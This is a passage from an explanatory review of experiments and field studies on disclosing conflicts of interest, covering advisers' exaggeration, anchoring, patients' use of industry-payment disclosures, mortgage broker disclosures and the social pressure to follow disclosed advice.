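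If the advice had stayed the same, the extra discounting would have removed almost half of the average overestimate. With a hidden conflict, the average estimate was about $31,000 too high, and disclosure led people to subtract another $14,400. This calculation may overstate the benefit, since some people may have discounted more because the advice looked implausibly high. But it suggests that much of the harm came from the advisers' reaction to disclosure, and that a weak correction can still be useful when the adviser doesn't react.

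Sunita Sah later repeated the house-price study, and the advisers again gave more biased advice with disclosure than without it. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the replication as successful. The results for advisees were much weaker, with little or no evidence that disclosure made their estimates higher or less accurate, or that it led them to discount the advice more. When Sah combined the replication with the original study, advisees still earned less with disclosure.

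The replication found no increase in discounting after disclosure. Although this fails to reproduce one of the original findings, it is bad news for disclosure, which is supposed to help by making people discount biased advice more. If they don't do so after reading that their adviser profits from a high estimate, the notice has not protected them.

Medical Xpress (2014) describes an online game that reproduced the earlier results, including the effect on advisers, with a different task. In the game, 97 pairs estimated the number of filled dots on a grid, with gift cards as prizes. Advisees saw only a small part of the grid, and advisers earned more if the estimate was too high.

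### Why people correct too little

One reason people don't correct enough is anchoring, the tendency for a judgment to stay close to a number that someone has just seen. Cain illustrates it with a question that Russo and Shoemaker put to volunteers. They asked each person to add 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treat the result as a year, and say whether Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe before or after it. They then asked for the exact year, which was 451. People with higher digits guessed later dates, even though everyone knew that the phone number was irrelevant.

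Advice from someone with a conflict of interest is harder to ignore than an irrelevant number, such as a phone number, because it usually contains some information. Cain and Moore tested whether a warning about manipulation puts people on their guard. They asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the US population, and more accurate answers gave the students a better chance of winning $100. Before each answer, the students saw a suggested figure that was either 50% too high or 50% too low. For the US population, then 281 million, the suggestion was either 422 million or 141 million.

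The students also received one of four disclosures about the suggestions:

- someone was trying to make them answer too high;
- someone was trying to make them answer too low;
- the figures were random;
- someone may have been trying to make them answer "one way or another", in the style of a vague legal notice.

Students' answers were about 0.7 standard deviations higher after high suggestions than after low ones, and the wording of the disclosure made no significant difference. Even students who knew whether the suggestions were meant to raise or lower their answers did not reliably adjust in the opposite direction. With 112 students across eight combinations of suggestion and disclosure, the study could have missed a modest benefit from disclosure, but it would probably have detected a large one.

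Cain also cites a mock trial by Hastie, Schkade and Payne, in which the judge told jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence. The median award was $15 million when the plaintiff's lawyer asked for $15 million to $50 million, and $50 million when the lawyer asked for $50 million to $150 million. The jurors may have felt they were resisting the lawyer by choosing the bottom of the range each time, even though the lawyer had set the range.

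Even without anchoring, advisees would need some model of how an adviser behaves to work out how much to subtract, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) point out in *The Limits of Transparency*. The note on the coin-jar form gave the direction of the bias but not its size. Cain adds that most people imagine conflicts of interest as deliberate corruption, although the bias is often unintentional. Someone who is sure their adviser is honest may therefore see no need to correct.

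People correct better for biased advice when they can compare it with unbiased advice. In another of the 2011 experiments, participants who received only conflicted advice barely discounted it, whether or not the conflict was disclosed. They gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. But according to Loewenstein and colleagues, this worked only under nearly perfect conditions. Participants had to know which adviser had the conflict, the conflicted advice had to be clearly biased, and both pieces of advice had to arrive together.

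### Why advisers exaggerate more

Cain and colleagues proposed two explanations. In strategic exaggeration, advisers inflate their advice to offset the discount they expect. In moral licensing, disclosure eases advisers' guilt because the advisee has had fair warning. For example, a broker who earns commission on a fund and expects clients to discount any praise by a fifth would, under strategic exaggeration, praise the fund more warmly to compensate. Under moral licensing, the broker may expect no discount but feel freer to oversell.

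The evidence for strategic exaggeration is mixed. Loewenstein and colleagues concede that the strategy isn't entirely logical, since an adviser who gains from more biased advice could have given it before the disclosure. When they and their co-workers tested the idea directly, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased. A smaller group made theirs less biased, apparently because they thought an advisee who knew about the conflict would dismiss an obvious exaggeration.

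A companion study gave more support to moral licensing. Participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone with biased advice after a disclosure, though people don't always act on such judgments. By contrast, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* reports an experiment in which disclosure made no difference overall. The researchers measured how advisers expected people to react, so they could separate strategic motives from moral ones. Advisers didn't expect a drastic reaction to disclosure, and they didn't find deception more acceptable after it.

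So the exaggeration is better supported than either explanation of it, and the two explanations call for different remedies. If advisers exaggerate because they expect clients to discount their advice, a regulator could try to persuade them that blatant exaggeration will backfire. If they exaggerate because disclosure relieves their guilt, the regulator would need to keep reminding them of their duty to the client.

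### Reputation, penalties and professional norms

In the original coin-jar experiment, advisers were anonymous and faced no penalty for bad advice, and estimators had almost no other information. Several researchers have asked whether disclosure works better when advisers face some of the pressures of a real profession.

In *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, Koch and Schmidt (2010) first reproduced the original result that disclosure led to more biased reports. The effect shrank, or even reversed, as participants gained experience and could build reputations. Koch and Schmidt had suggested in an earlier version, *Disclosing conflict of interest* (2006), that the harm might be an artefact of using inexperienced participants and might matter less for auditors, who are experienced. They also reported in both versions that disclosure can get in the way of building a reputation.

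In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) added penalties. They paired 202 students as investors and advisers for a single round. The investor had 100 points, worth $10, and could put any amount into a risky asset. The investment doubled if the investor predicted a hidden number to within 10, and otherwise lost half its value. The adviser knew the number lay between 26 and 50, so the unbiased suggestion was 38. But the adviser earned more if the investor predicted a higher number. The actual number was 32.

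Some investors could also choose in advance to penalise bad advice. If they then lost money, they paid 10 points, and the adviser lost 25 points if the suggestion had been more than 10 away from the actual number. These are the averages, in points:

| | Adviser's bias | Investor's adjustment | Investor's error | Investor's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither disclosure nor penalties | 20 | 5 | 22 | 93 |
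| Penalties only | 20 | 8 | 23 | 102 |
| Disclosure only | 15 | 6 | 22 | 112 |
| Disclosure and penalties | 10 | 3 | 14 | 134 |

When conflicts of interest were disclosed and investors could also impose a penalty, both the bias in the advice and the errors in investors' predictions were significantly smaller. Only 15% of those investors used the penalty, so the threat of it seems to account for most of the improvement. Disclosure alone didn't make the advice more biased, unlike in the coin-jar experiment.

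But the investors in the most successful group adjusted the advice the least, by only 3 points. The difference from the other groups wasn't significant, and Church and Kuang call the adjustment "woefully inadequate" in all four. Investors did better because they received better advice, and they kept following it closely. Disclosure succeeded here in disciplining advisers, but this gives no reason to think that it helps people correct advice that is still biased.

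When the conflict was disclosed and there were no penalties, 22% of investors protected themselves by putting nothing into the risky asset, compared with none when the conflict was hidden. Investors could refuse to act on the advice, an option the estimators in the coin-jar experiment did not have. Refusing is easier than working out how much to subtract from the advice, but it means giving up any gain that good advice would have brought.

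The effect of disclosure may also depend on professional norms. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, argues that disclosure makes advisers think about whose interests usually come first in their setting. After disclosure, ordinary participants tended to give more biased advice when they played financial advisers and less biased advice when they played medical ones. Professional advisers in both fields typically became less biased. The student experiments may therefore overstate how biased trained professionals become after disclosure.

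Reputation doesn't always make disclosure effective, though. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports an experiment with 72 people. Each client chose between two advisers, using star ratings from earlier clients. The chosen adviser estimated the value of two jars of coins, and the client picked a jar and kept its value. Advisers earned $0.75 for each client who chose them, plus $0.50 if the client picked Jar A. An extra star over the rival raised an adviser's chance of being chosen by about 32 percentage points, so advisers had a financial reason to protect their ratings.

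Advisers showed no bias towards Jar A when their bonus for it was secret, but when clients knew about the bonus, advisers valued the same jar about 52 cents higher when it was Jar A than when it was Jar B. Clients didn't rate these advisers significantly lower, and they gave the estimates as much weight as when the bonus was secret. With the estimates held equal, they were even 12 percentage points less likely to pick Jar B, which earned the adviser nothing. Deck and Tracy suggest that clients didn't fully grasp the conflict and may have wanted to help the adviser, which is a different problem from correcting too little.

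Deck and Tracy acknowledge that the bonus was small compared with what advisers earned from being chosen. A larger bonus might have biased their advice even when it was secret, and disclosure would then have had a bias to correct.

### Was the lying too easy to spot?

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the experiments favourable to disclosure made lying unrealistically easy to identify. Advisers in those experiments often had no excuse for biased advice, whereas a doctor who prescribes a sponsor's painkiller can usually say, and often believes, that the patient needed it.

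Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a very narrow range for the true value, and many still suggested figures outside it. Feedback after the round could expose the lie, so advisees who read the next disclosure already knew the adviser had deceived them. In Church and Kuang's experiment, the system automatically fined bad advisers once an investor had chosen the penalty. In some of Sah's experiments, the medical advisers knew that one option was clearly better for the patient, while the financial advisers had more room for doubt, so the two settings differed in more than their norms. Sah corrected this in other versions, but Cain and Banker say those versions show only that disclosure reduces deliberate lying.

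Cain helped to design the original experiments and so has a stake in the dispute, but much of the reply holds up. Church and Kuang had already conceded that penalties would have "less teeth" where investors can't tell bias from bad luck. Deck and Tracy's result is also consistent with the reply. The value of a jar of coins is hard to judge, so their advisers could always claim an honest mistake, and disclosure made their advice worse despite the ratings. But Deck and Tracy's experiment differed from Koch and Schmidt's in other ways too, so it doesn't show why the results diverged.

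The reply is less convincing about Church and Kuang's investors who had disclosure but whose advisers faced no penalties. Each pair met only once, so an exposed lie couldn't hurt the adviser in a later round, yet disclosure still didn't increase the bias. The investors' freedom to walk away is a better explanation, although with only 23 pairs in that group, a moderate increase could have gone undetected.

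Cain and Banker worry mainly about unintentional bias, but the experiments on both sides of the debate have mostly studied advisers who knew that their advice was skewed. In the house-price study from Cain and Banker's side, advisers who disclosed their conflict suggested prices about $51,600 above what they privately believed, so they knew that they were exaggerating. If the conflict had also distorted their beliefs, their private estimates should have been higher than those of advisers with aligned pay, but the two were about the same. In the coin-jar experiment, conflicted advisers privately valued the jars about a dollar higher, though the difference wasn't significant. An adviser who sincerely believes a biased recommendation might respond to disclosure quite differently.

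## Do patients and investors notice and use disclosures in practice?

Patients rarely notice disclosures they have to look up. When a hospital mails them the information, many more take it in, but it has little effect on whether they trust their doctor or keep their appointment. In a US government study, a disclosure led a significant share of mortgage customers to choose a more expensive loan.

People can therefore miss a disclosure, see it without using it, or use it wrongly. A more prominent notice helps only people who missed it and would have used it well. It does nothing for someone who has already read and ignored it, and it could harm someone who misunderstands it. Missing the disclosure violates one of the four conditions for protection, that the user reads it, while ignoring or misusing it violates the condition that the user corrects by roughly the right amount.

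### Disclosures that people have to look up

Since September 2014, anyone has been able to look up what drug and device companies pay a US doctor. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires companies to report the payments, and the government publishes them in a database called Open Payments. Supporters of the law hoped patients would take the payments into account and that publicity would deter doctors from accepting them.

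Drexel University's *Two-Thirds of Americans See Docs Who Got Paid by Drug Companies* describes a survey in which about 65% of respondents had recently visited a doctor who had received money or gifts from industry, but only 5% knew that their doctor had.

Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of the public disclosure of industry payments information on patients*, tested whether the database had changed this. They surveyed 2,180 adults around the time of its release and again two years later. Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont already had their own disclosure laws, so people there served as a comparison group. Subtracting the change in those states removes trends that affected the whole country:

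effect of the database = (change where the information was new) − (change in the three comparison states)

By this measure, the database raised the share of people who knew that payment information was public by 9.6 percentage points. But where the information was new, the share rose by only 3.2 points, from 9.8% to 13%. About two thirds of the estimated effect comes from subtracting a 6.7-point fall in the comparison states, which probably happened because news coverage around the first survey had faded.

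The database did not measurably change how many people knew whether their own doctor had taken payments. Two years after its release, only 3% knew. An earlier survey that Kanter and colleagues cite found that 1.5% of respondents had used the database.

Some people may not look for disclosures because they don't care, but finding them is also difficult. Hwong, Sah and Lehmann asked 278 people to search for their own doctor on a payments website, and only 7.9% found the doctor (*The Effects of Public Disclosure of Industry Payments to Physicians*, 2017).

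A British study gave people more time and found the same problem. In *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’*, McCartney, Metsis and colleagues (2023) gave each volunteer the name of a health professional with a public role and suggested spending about ten minutes looking for that person's declared interests. Of the 297 volunteers who agreed to search, 169 reported some information, 61 found at least one relevant declaration, and five found everything on a list the researchers had checked with the professional. The researchers marked generously, and most participants worked or were training in health care, so ordinary patients would probably do worse. Yet 85% of participants thought it was definitely or probably important to know about such declarations.

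A public website is nevertheless often the only disclosure. The Cleveland Clinic, a large US hospital system, reviews a doctor's ties to a company if the doctor uses or prescribes its products and either earned at least $20,000 from it in a year or owns more than 5% of it. Derwin, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Practice*, report that the clinic reviewed 157 such conflicts between 2016 and 2021. In 79 of them, it decided that a listing on its website was enough. If its patients behave like the Americans in the national surveys, very few will have looked at the listing.

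### A disclosure that arrives by post

The Cleveland Clinic has also tested a disclosure that patients don't have to look for. Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021), in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, ran a randomised experiment there with 1,903 patients in 2015 and 2016. Each patient had an appointment with a doctor who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. Before the visit, each received one of five letters, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Physician Disclosures in the Real World of Conflicting Interests* lists:

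- an ordinary appointment reminder;
- a reminder that disclosed the doctor's financial relationship;
- a disclosure that also explained the risks of such relationships;
- a disclosure that also explained their benefits;
- a disclosure that explained both.

Sah (2023) explains in *The paradox of disclosure* why the study used a letter from the hospital. A letter should put less social pressure on patients than a disclosure made by the doctor in person, and it gives them time to think. The researchers also tested the wording on patients to check that they understood it, so this disclosure was prepared more carefully than most real ones.

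After their appointments, 867 of 1,276 eligible patients answered a survey, and those who had received a disclosure letter knew significantly more about their doctor's financial relationships. Sah puts awareness of the conflict at 57%. Some patients might have known without the letter, for instance from the doctor's biography on the clinic's website, which has listed such ties since 2008. But only 3% to 5% of people in the national surveys knew about payments to their own doctor, so most of the patients who knew probably found out from the letter.

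This knowledge had no detectable effect on trust in the doctor or the hospital. Patients who received a disclosure were no more likely to miss or cancel their appointment, and explaining the risks or benefits made no significant difference to any outcome. The results were similar among new patients and among patients who remembered the letter.

Two thirds of the patients said that such disclosures did not influence their decisions about care, and only 6% of those who remembered the letter said it had affected their opinion of their doctor. Sah suggests that patients were motivated to keep trusting their doctors. People may worry about industry money in general but make an exception for their own doctor, especially when they are ill and would find it hard to look for another.

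This study is the clearest evidence that people can see a disclosure without using it, but trust and attendance are indirect measures of use. A patient could keep the appointment, trust the surgeon, and still ask whether a rival company's implant would work as well. The study also doesn't establish how much patients should have discounted their doctors' advice. If a doctor is paid to advise a maker of heart valves, a patient who has come about asthma could reasonably ignore the payment, because it may have no bearing on the advice.

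The experiment could also have missed a small loss of trust. The researchers designed it to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points between any two letters, a little under half a standard deviation on their trust scale. Pooling the four disclosure letters and comparing them with the ordinary reminder is a more sensitive test, so a large effect is unlikely.

Some patients may ignore a disclosure because they don't know what to do with it. HealthDay's *Financial Disclosure by Physicians Builds Patient Trust* reports on an earlier trial that sent patients in Boston and Los Angeles letters about their doctors' financial incentives. About a third of recipients in each city felt confident that they could judge how the incentives affected their care, compared with 17.8% of patients in Boston and 26.4% in Los Angeles who received no letter. Most recipients still lacked that confidence,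 and more than a fifth of those who remembered the letter said it had increased their trust.

People seem more willing to lower their rating of a doctor they don't know. Hwong and colleagues randomly assigned participants to view website records of doctors who had received nothing, $250 to $300, or more than $13,000. A control group didn't see the website. Doctors who had received nothing averaged 3.36 for honesty and those who had received the most averaged 2.75, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation. Their ratings for fidelity, or loyalty to the patient's interests, were 3.19 and 2.89. The payments didn't affect ratings of competence, which makes sense because a payment is a reason to doubt a doctor's motives more than their skill.

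The roughly 22 participants who found their own doctor on the website also rated that doctor lower on honesty and fidelity the more the doctor had been paid. This is hard to reconcile with the Cleveland results, although the group was very small and payments were not randomly assigned. Timing may explain part of the difference. Hwong and colleagues asked for ratings after participants had looked at the payments, whereas the Cleveland patients saw their doctor between reading the letter and answering the survey, and a reassuring consultation could easily outweigh a paragraph in a letter.

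### Distrust of doctors who took no money

Publishing payments to doctors may reduce trust even among people who never look them up. In *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (2019), Kanter, Carpenter and two colleagues used the same national surveys to study trust among 1,388 people who named the same doctor both times. Respondents rated their agreement with five statements, such as "My doctor is extremely thorough and careful", from 1 to 5, giving a total score between 5 and 25.

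After the database opened, people's trust in their own doctors, which had averaged 20.5 points, fell by 0.56 points (2.7%) relative to the comparison states. This is as if just over half of the respondents had each lowered one of their five answers by one step. Trust in the medical profession started much lower, at about 15 points, and fell by 0.35.

Only 3% of these people knew whether their own doctor had taken payments. If they had accounted for the whole fall in trust, each of them would have had to lose almost 19 points on a scale that spans only 20, so trust must also have fallen among people who didn't know. Since about 35% of patients see doctors who receive no payments, Kanter and colleagues infer that those doctors lost some trust too, though they did not directly compare trust in paid and unpaid doctors.

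They suspect that the news coverage was responsible, because it focused on the minority of doctors who received very large payments. The median annual payment to a doctor in 2015 was only $201. Someone who reads about a surgeon earning millions from a device maker may become a little more suspicious of their own family doctor.

It is not irrational for a patient who can't tell which doctors take money to trust all of them a little less, but this corrects poorly for bias because it discounts an unpaid doctor's advice as much as a paid doctor's. Better information about individual doctors might help. People who knew that their doctor had taken nothing scored 1.56 points higher on trust than people who didn't know either way, and Derwin and colleagues report that Cleveland patients who were unsure about their doctor's conflict trusted the doctor less. But both findings are only associations,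 and the first is based on very few people. Patients who already trust their doctor may assume that the doctor takes no money.

The evidence for the fall itself is also weaker than the evidence for the Cleveland results. Only 144 respondents lived in the comparison states, and something else that changed there between 2014 and 2016 could have affected the estimate. When the researchers compared states within the Northeast, the fall was not quite statistically significant. They also excluded everyone who had changed doctors, including anyone who had left because of the payments. Hwong and colleagues found no effect of viewing the payments website on trust in the profession, but their experiment was probably too small to detect a change of two or three per cent.

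### A disclosure that led to worse choices

The clearest case of people using a disclosure wrongly comes from mortgages. In 2002, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed that mortgage brokers disclose their "yield spread premium", which a lender pays a broker for arranging a loan at an interest rate above the lender's standard one. The premium creates a serious conflict of interest, because the broker can earn more when the borrower pays a higher rate.

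Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, tested the proposed compensation disclosure in a controlled experiment with over 500 recent mortgage customers. They concluded that it was likely to confuse people and lead a significant proportion to choose a more expensive loan than others available. It also created a substantial bias against brokers' loans, even when these cost the same as a direct lender's loan or less. Two alternative disclosures they tested had similar adverse effects.

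In an invented example, a broker and a bank offer the same loan at the same interest rate, but the broker charges $3,000 in fees and the bank charges $3,400. The broker's form also discloses a $2,000 payment from the lender, which the interest rate already covers. A borrower who adds this payment to the fees counts it twice, concludes that the broker's loan costs $5,000, and chooses the bank, paying $400 too much.

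Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), where Lacko and Pappalardo worked, worried that the proposal applied to brokers but not to other mortgage providers. A bank that lends directly also profits from a higher interest rate, but it would not have had to disclose a similar figure. Borrowers could easily have assumed that the bank had no such interest. Borrowers who can compare the total cost of two loans also don't need to know the broker's pay to find the cheaper one.

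The mortgage customers could act on the disclosure just by choosing the other loan, while a Cleveland patient who wanted to act on the letter might have had to find another doctor. This may help explain why the mortgage customers overreacted and the patients barely reacted, although the two studies differed in many other ways.

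## When does disclosure make people more likely to follow biased advice?

Disclosure makes people more likely to follow biased advice when refusing would be awkward, or when the disclosure makes the adviser sound more expert. Admitting a conflict of interest may also make an adviser seem honest, but there is much less evidence that this makes people follow biased advice. People who read a plain disclosure on their own, and can easily ignore the adviser, tend to trust the advice less and follow it less often.

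In the coin-jar and house-price experiments, advisers did much of the harm by exaggerating more after disclosure. Disclosure can also leave advisees worse off when the advice stays the same, because it can make them more likely to follow it.

### The die-roll experiment

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired them as advisers and advisees. Each advisee would roll a die for a prize and had to choose between two lists of prizes:

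| Number rolled | Die A | Die B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 Amazon voucher | Milky Way bar |
| 2 | $5 gift card for several shops | $5 bookshop voucher |
| 3 | Snickers bar | Mr. Goodbar chocolate bar |
| 4 | Supermarket-brand cola | Coke |
| 5 | $5 Dunkin' Donuts card | $5 Starbucks card |
| 6 | Toblerone | $5 Gap card |

In a pre-test without advisers, 98% of 49 people preferred die A. On average, they would have paid $30 for die A's six prizes and $11 for die B's.

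Each adviser wrote a recommendation and a reason on a form that listed all the prizes. The adviser then handed the form to the advisee, a stranger, and watched the advisee choose. Advisees therefore had the same information as their advisers and could see for themselves which die was better. The advisers' rewards varied between three groups:

- No conflict (27 pairs): the adviser also got to roll a die, whatever the advisee chose.
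- Hidden conflict (52 pairs): the adviser got a roll only if the advisee chose die B, and had instructions not to mention this.
- Disclosed conflict (41 pairs): the adviser had the same incentive but had to explain it on the form, in a statement that ended "so it is in my interest that you choose die B".

Only 7% of advisees chose die B when the adviser had no conflict of interest, compared with 42% when the adviser had a hidden conflict and 76% when the conflict was disclosed.

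Worse advice explains little of that last increase. Among advisers with a conflict, 77% recommended die B without disclosure and 88% with it, which is not a significant difference. Among advisees whose adviser recommended die B, the share who took it still rose from 53% to 81%.

These advisees trusted the advice less when they knew about the conflict. On a five-point scale, they rated whether the adviser had put their interests first at an average of 2.86 with disclosure and 3.35 without it. They were also less pleased with their choice. But disclosure made them more eager to help the adviser (3.44 versus 3.03) and more uncomfortable about turning down the recommendation (3.14 versus 2.57).

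Choosing die B wasn't necessarily a mistake. Its prizes were worth about $15 less in total, so it cost an advisee about $2.50 on average, while the adviser gained a roll worth about $5. A generous person might happily make that trade, but these advisees didn't sound happy about it. If anything, they liked advisers slightly less when the advisers disclosed. They didn't rate those advisers as more honest either, so they probably weren't rewarding candour.

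Advisers seem to have felt freer to go against their own advice after disclosing the conflict. If the advisee chose die B, the adviser could pick either die for their own roll. In that situation, 62% of advisers who had disclosed picked die A, compared with 33% of those who had not. Sah and colleagues interpret this as moral licensing. Advisers who had hidden the conflict may have stuck with die B to feel that their advice had been sincere.

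The researchers repeated the experiment with 62 pairs, mostly students, raising the top prize to a $50 voucher and doubling the difference in value between the dice. Disclosure still increased the share of advisees who chose die B, from 30% to 75%. However, choosing die B cost an advisee only about $5 on average, a trivial amount compared with the cost of a bad mortgage.

### Why people follow advice they trust less

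The proposed explanation is that advisees hear the disclosure as a request. An adviser who writes that die B would earn them a prize is, in effect, asking for it. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, because many people who would give money to a panhandler (a beggar) if asked face to face would rather cross the street to avoid being asked.

Advisees who reported more pressure were more likely to choose die B, and this pressure statistically accounted for much of the effect of disclosure. But they answered the questions about pressure after choosing, so some may have reported it to make sense of their choice. In later die-roll experiments, which provide better evidence, fewer people gave in when they could decide in private.

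*Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), by the same three researchers, describes a second pressure, the fear of signalling distrust. Suppose a doctor recommends a clinical trial to a patient who would rather stay on their current drug. Normally the doctor could attribute a refusal to caution. But if the doctor has just disclosed that they receive a fee for each patient who joins, refusing seems to imply that the patient thinks the fee has corrupted the advice. The patient may agree to the trial to avoid giving that impression.

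In an experiment that tested this with real money, a trained assistant offered 253 ferry passengers $5 for completing a short survey. Passengers could then swap the $5 for a lottery that paid between $0 and $10, with an average of $4.72. Only 8% chose the lottery when the assistant gave no advice, and 20% did when he recommended it. When he also disclosed that he would get a small bonus, 42% chose it, although passengers trusted him less. In another group he mentioned the lottery's risk instead of the bonus, and 17% chose it, so the extra conversation doesn't explain the increase.

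The effect appeared only among women: 47% chose the lottery after the disclosure, compared with 15% without it. For men, the figures were 29% and 32%. The researchers hadn't predicted this difference, and it is hard to interpret because there was only one adviser, a middle-aged man who knew which script he was delivering. It is also unclear which kind of pressure caused the effect. Fear of signalling distrust rose only slightly (p = 0.07), and the rise in pressure to help the adviser was not significant.

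In three other experiments, participants imagined that they were patients and listened to a recording of a doctor. Disclosure made them more afraid of signalling distrust every time, including when they knew that the law required it, but it didn't make them more likely to follow the advice:

| Setting | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Die roll, adviser watching | 42% chose the worse die | 76% |
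| Die roll with better prizes, adviser watching | 30% chose the worse die | 75% |
| Ferry lottery, adviser present | 20% chose the lottery | 42% |
| Recorded doctor, referral fee for a trial | 3.48 out of 5 | 3.30 |
| Recorded doctor, payment for a procedure | 3.73 out of 5 | 3.14 |
| Recorded doctor, recruiting for their own study | 3.01 out of 5 | 2.69 (small conflict), 2.51 (large) |

The scores out of 5 are participants' ratings of how likely they were to follow the advice. The fall from 3.48 to 3.30 was not significant, but the falls in the last two rows were.

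*Insinuation Anxiety* suggests that people imagining themselves as patients refuse too easily because they underestimate how uncomfortable it is to refuse someone in person. That is plausible, but the stakes also differ. The face-to-face experiments involved trivial sums, and a patient has more to lose from a biased recommendation than a passenger who gives up 28 cents on average. Nobody has run the same test with real doctors and patients, which would be hard to justify ethically.

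### Surgeons who admit a bias

The advisers in the die-roll experiments knew that their advice was self-serving, whereas a surgeon who recommends surgery usually believes in it. Sah cites survey figures in which 79% of male surgeons would choose surgery if they had localised prostate cancer, and 92% of radiation oncologists would choose radiation. The two treatments have similar death and complication rates over five years. Some surgeons tell patients that they lean towards surgery, which discloses the bias itself rather than just a reason to suspect it.

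Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, analysed recorded consultations at hospitals for US military veterans. Of 219 men with prostate cancer, 35 had a surgeon who acknowledged a bias towards surgery, and 25 of those 35 (71%) chose surgery, compared with 47 (26%) of the other 184 men (University of Utah, *When Doctors Admit Bias Patients Are More Likely Trust Them*, 2016). The two groups had shown similar preferences before the consultation, and the difference in their choices persisted after the researchers allowed for factors such as the stage of the disease.

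But surgeons who admitted a bias also recommended surgery more forcefully, which could explain part of the difference. They may also have been more willing to admit their bias to patients who became more favorable to surgery during the conversation.

A randomised experiment removed these complications. The researchers showed 447 men without prostate cancer a video of an actor playing a surgeon who described surgery and radiation. In half of the videos, the surgeon also admitted to bias. Of the men who heard the admission, 74% chose surgery, compared with 64% of those who didn't. This ten-point gap is much smaller than the 45-point gap in the hospitals, which suggests that the admission alone caused only part of the hospital gap. The same words may also have less effect when they come from an actor in a video than from a patient's own surgeon.

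The admission made men more aware of the bias, with 66% thinking the surgeon was probably biased, compared with 40% in the other group. Yet more of them chose surgery, so recognising a bias is not enough to make people correct for it. They also rated the surgeon's expertise more highly, which statistically explained why more of them chose surgery.

The wording may have contributed to this result. The actor said, "I'm a surgeon so I know more about surgery than radiation", a sentence taken from one of the real consultations. The actor was claiming expertise as well as admitting a bias, so the experiment can't show whether admitting the bias alone would have had the same effect. A careful listener might instead have concluded that someone who knows less about radiation is poorly placed to compare the two treatments.

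### Sponsored posts that seem more expert

*Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found a similar effect with an ordinary financial conflict. Participants aged 18 to 24 read a popular blogger's post about making a small flat seem bigger. The post praised Apartment Guide, a home rental website. Some versions added, in larger bold type, that Apartment Guide had sponsored the post and paid for the review.

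Readers who saw the disclosure trusted the blogger's expertise more and were more willing to take the blogger's advice, share the post and click through to the website. Although the disclosure wasn't hidden, fewer than half of the readers who saw it could recall it afterwards. Sah concludes that most of them processed it automatically, perhaps taking a sponsor's interest as a sign that the blogger was good.

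In another experiment, some readers had to write down their thoughts about the disclosure. This made the post less persuasive, but often still at least as persuasive as the version without a disclosure. Only these readers saw the blogger as more biased.

The researchers also examined more than 150,000 posts from 99 leading fashion and beauty blogs. Only 346 disclosed a conflict of interest, and these drew more positive comments than the rest. This result is consistent with the experiments, but it is weak evidence on its own because bloggers choose which sponsors to accept and when to disclose them, and sponsored posts may be better produced.

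By contrast, *Effects of Different Sponsorship Disclosure Message Types on Consumers’ Trust and Attitudes* reports an online experiment in which disclosing sponsorship generally lowered trust in a product reviewer. The findings may differ because readers wanted different things from the text. Payment gives readers a direct reason to doubt a product review, but tips on arranging furniture are useful regardless of who paid for them.

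### The trust penalty for good advice

People can lose trust in even good advice when the adviser discloses a conflict of interest. Sah and Feiler ran six experiments with 1,766 people, and in nearly all the experiments the adviser recommended the best option. The advice was given in writing or in an imagined scenario, so there was little social pressure to follow it.

In the first experiment, clients chose between two portfolios with average prizes of $17 and $13. The adviser recommended the $17 portfolio. Some clients also learned that the adviser would get a $10 bonus if they followed this recommendation, so the adviser's interests matched their own. Of the clients who learned about the bonus, 33% wanted a different adviser for their next decision, compared with 14% of those who didn't.

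Clients who knew every possible prize, and so could check the advice, reacted similarly. The disclosure led some of them to correct for a bias that wasn't there. With the disclosure, 13% chose the worse portfolio, compared with 4% without it.

Another experiment measured the lost trust in dollars. The adviser had supposedly already divided $10 between themselves and the client. Clients could accept whatever share the adviser had left them or take a guaranteed sum instead. On average, clients would accept the adviser's share once the guaranteed sum fell to $3.69, or to $3.13 if the adviser had earlier disclosed a bonus.

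Sah and Feiler's explanation is that people ask what kind of adviser gets into such a position, and judge the adviser's character accordingly. Two further experiments support this. In both, the adviser would get the bonus only if the client chose the worse portfolio:

| | Wanted a new adviser, no disclosure | Wanted a new adviser, disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser recommends the worse portfolio | 32% | 56% |
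| Adviser recommends the better portfolio | 19% | 20% |
| Same, in a second experiment | 14% | 18% |
| Same, and the client knows the adviser didn't choose the bonus scheme | not tested | 7% |

Advising against self-interest therefore cancelled the penalty but didn't earn the adviser extra trust. Trustworthiness ratings rose significantly above the level without disclosure only when clients also learned that the adviser didn't control the bonus scheme.

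A medical scenario produced a similar rise. Participants imagined that a doctor advised against a CT scan for their daughter after a minor car accident. They were more willing to listen to the doctor in future if the doctor added that, as in most hospitals, each scan brought in a payment. But every participant who heard about the payment also heard that it was standard practice, so the experiment doesn't show which piece of information caused the rise.

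These results conflict less with the surgeon and blog studies than they seem to. Sah and Feiler's clients had little to read apart from the disclosure, so they probably thought about it, while the blog readers had a whole post to distract them. The studies also emphasised different kinds of trust. Someone can believe that a paid adviser is less principled but more knowledgeable, and whether they follow the advice depends on which belief matters more to them.

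### Three routes to compliance

If a broker tells a client about the commission on a fund and the client then buys it, the disclosure could have encouraged the purchase by creating social pressure or by making the broker seem more expert or more honest.

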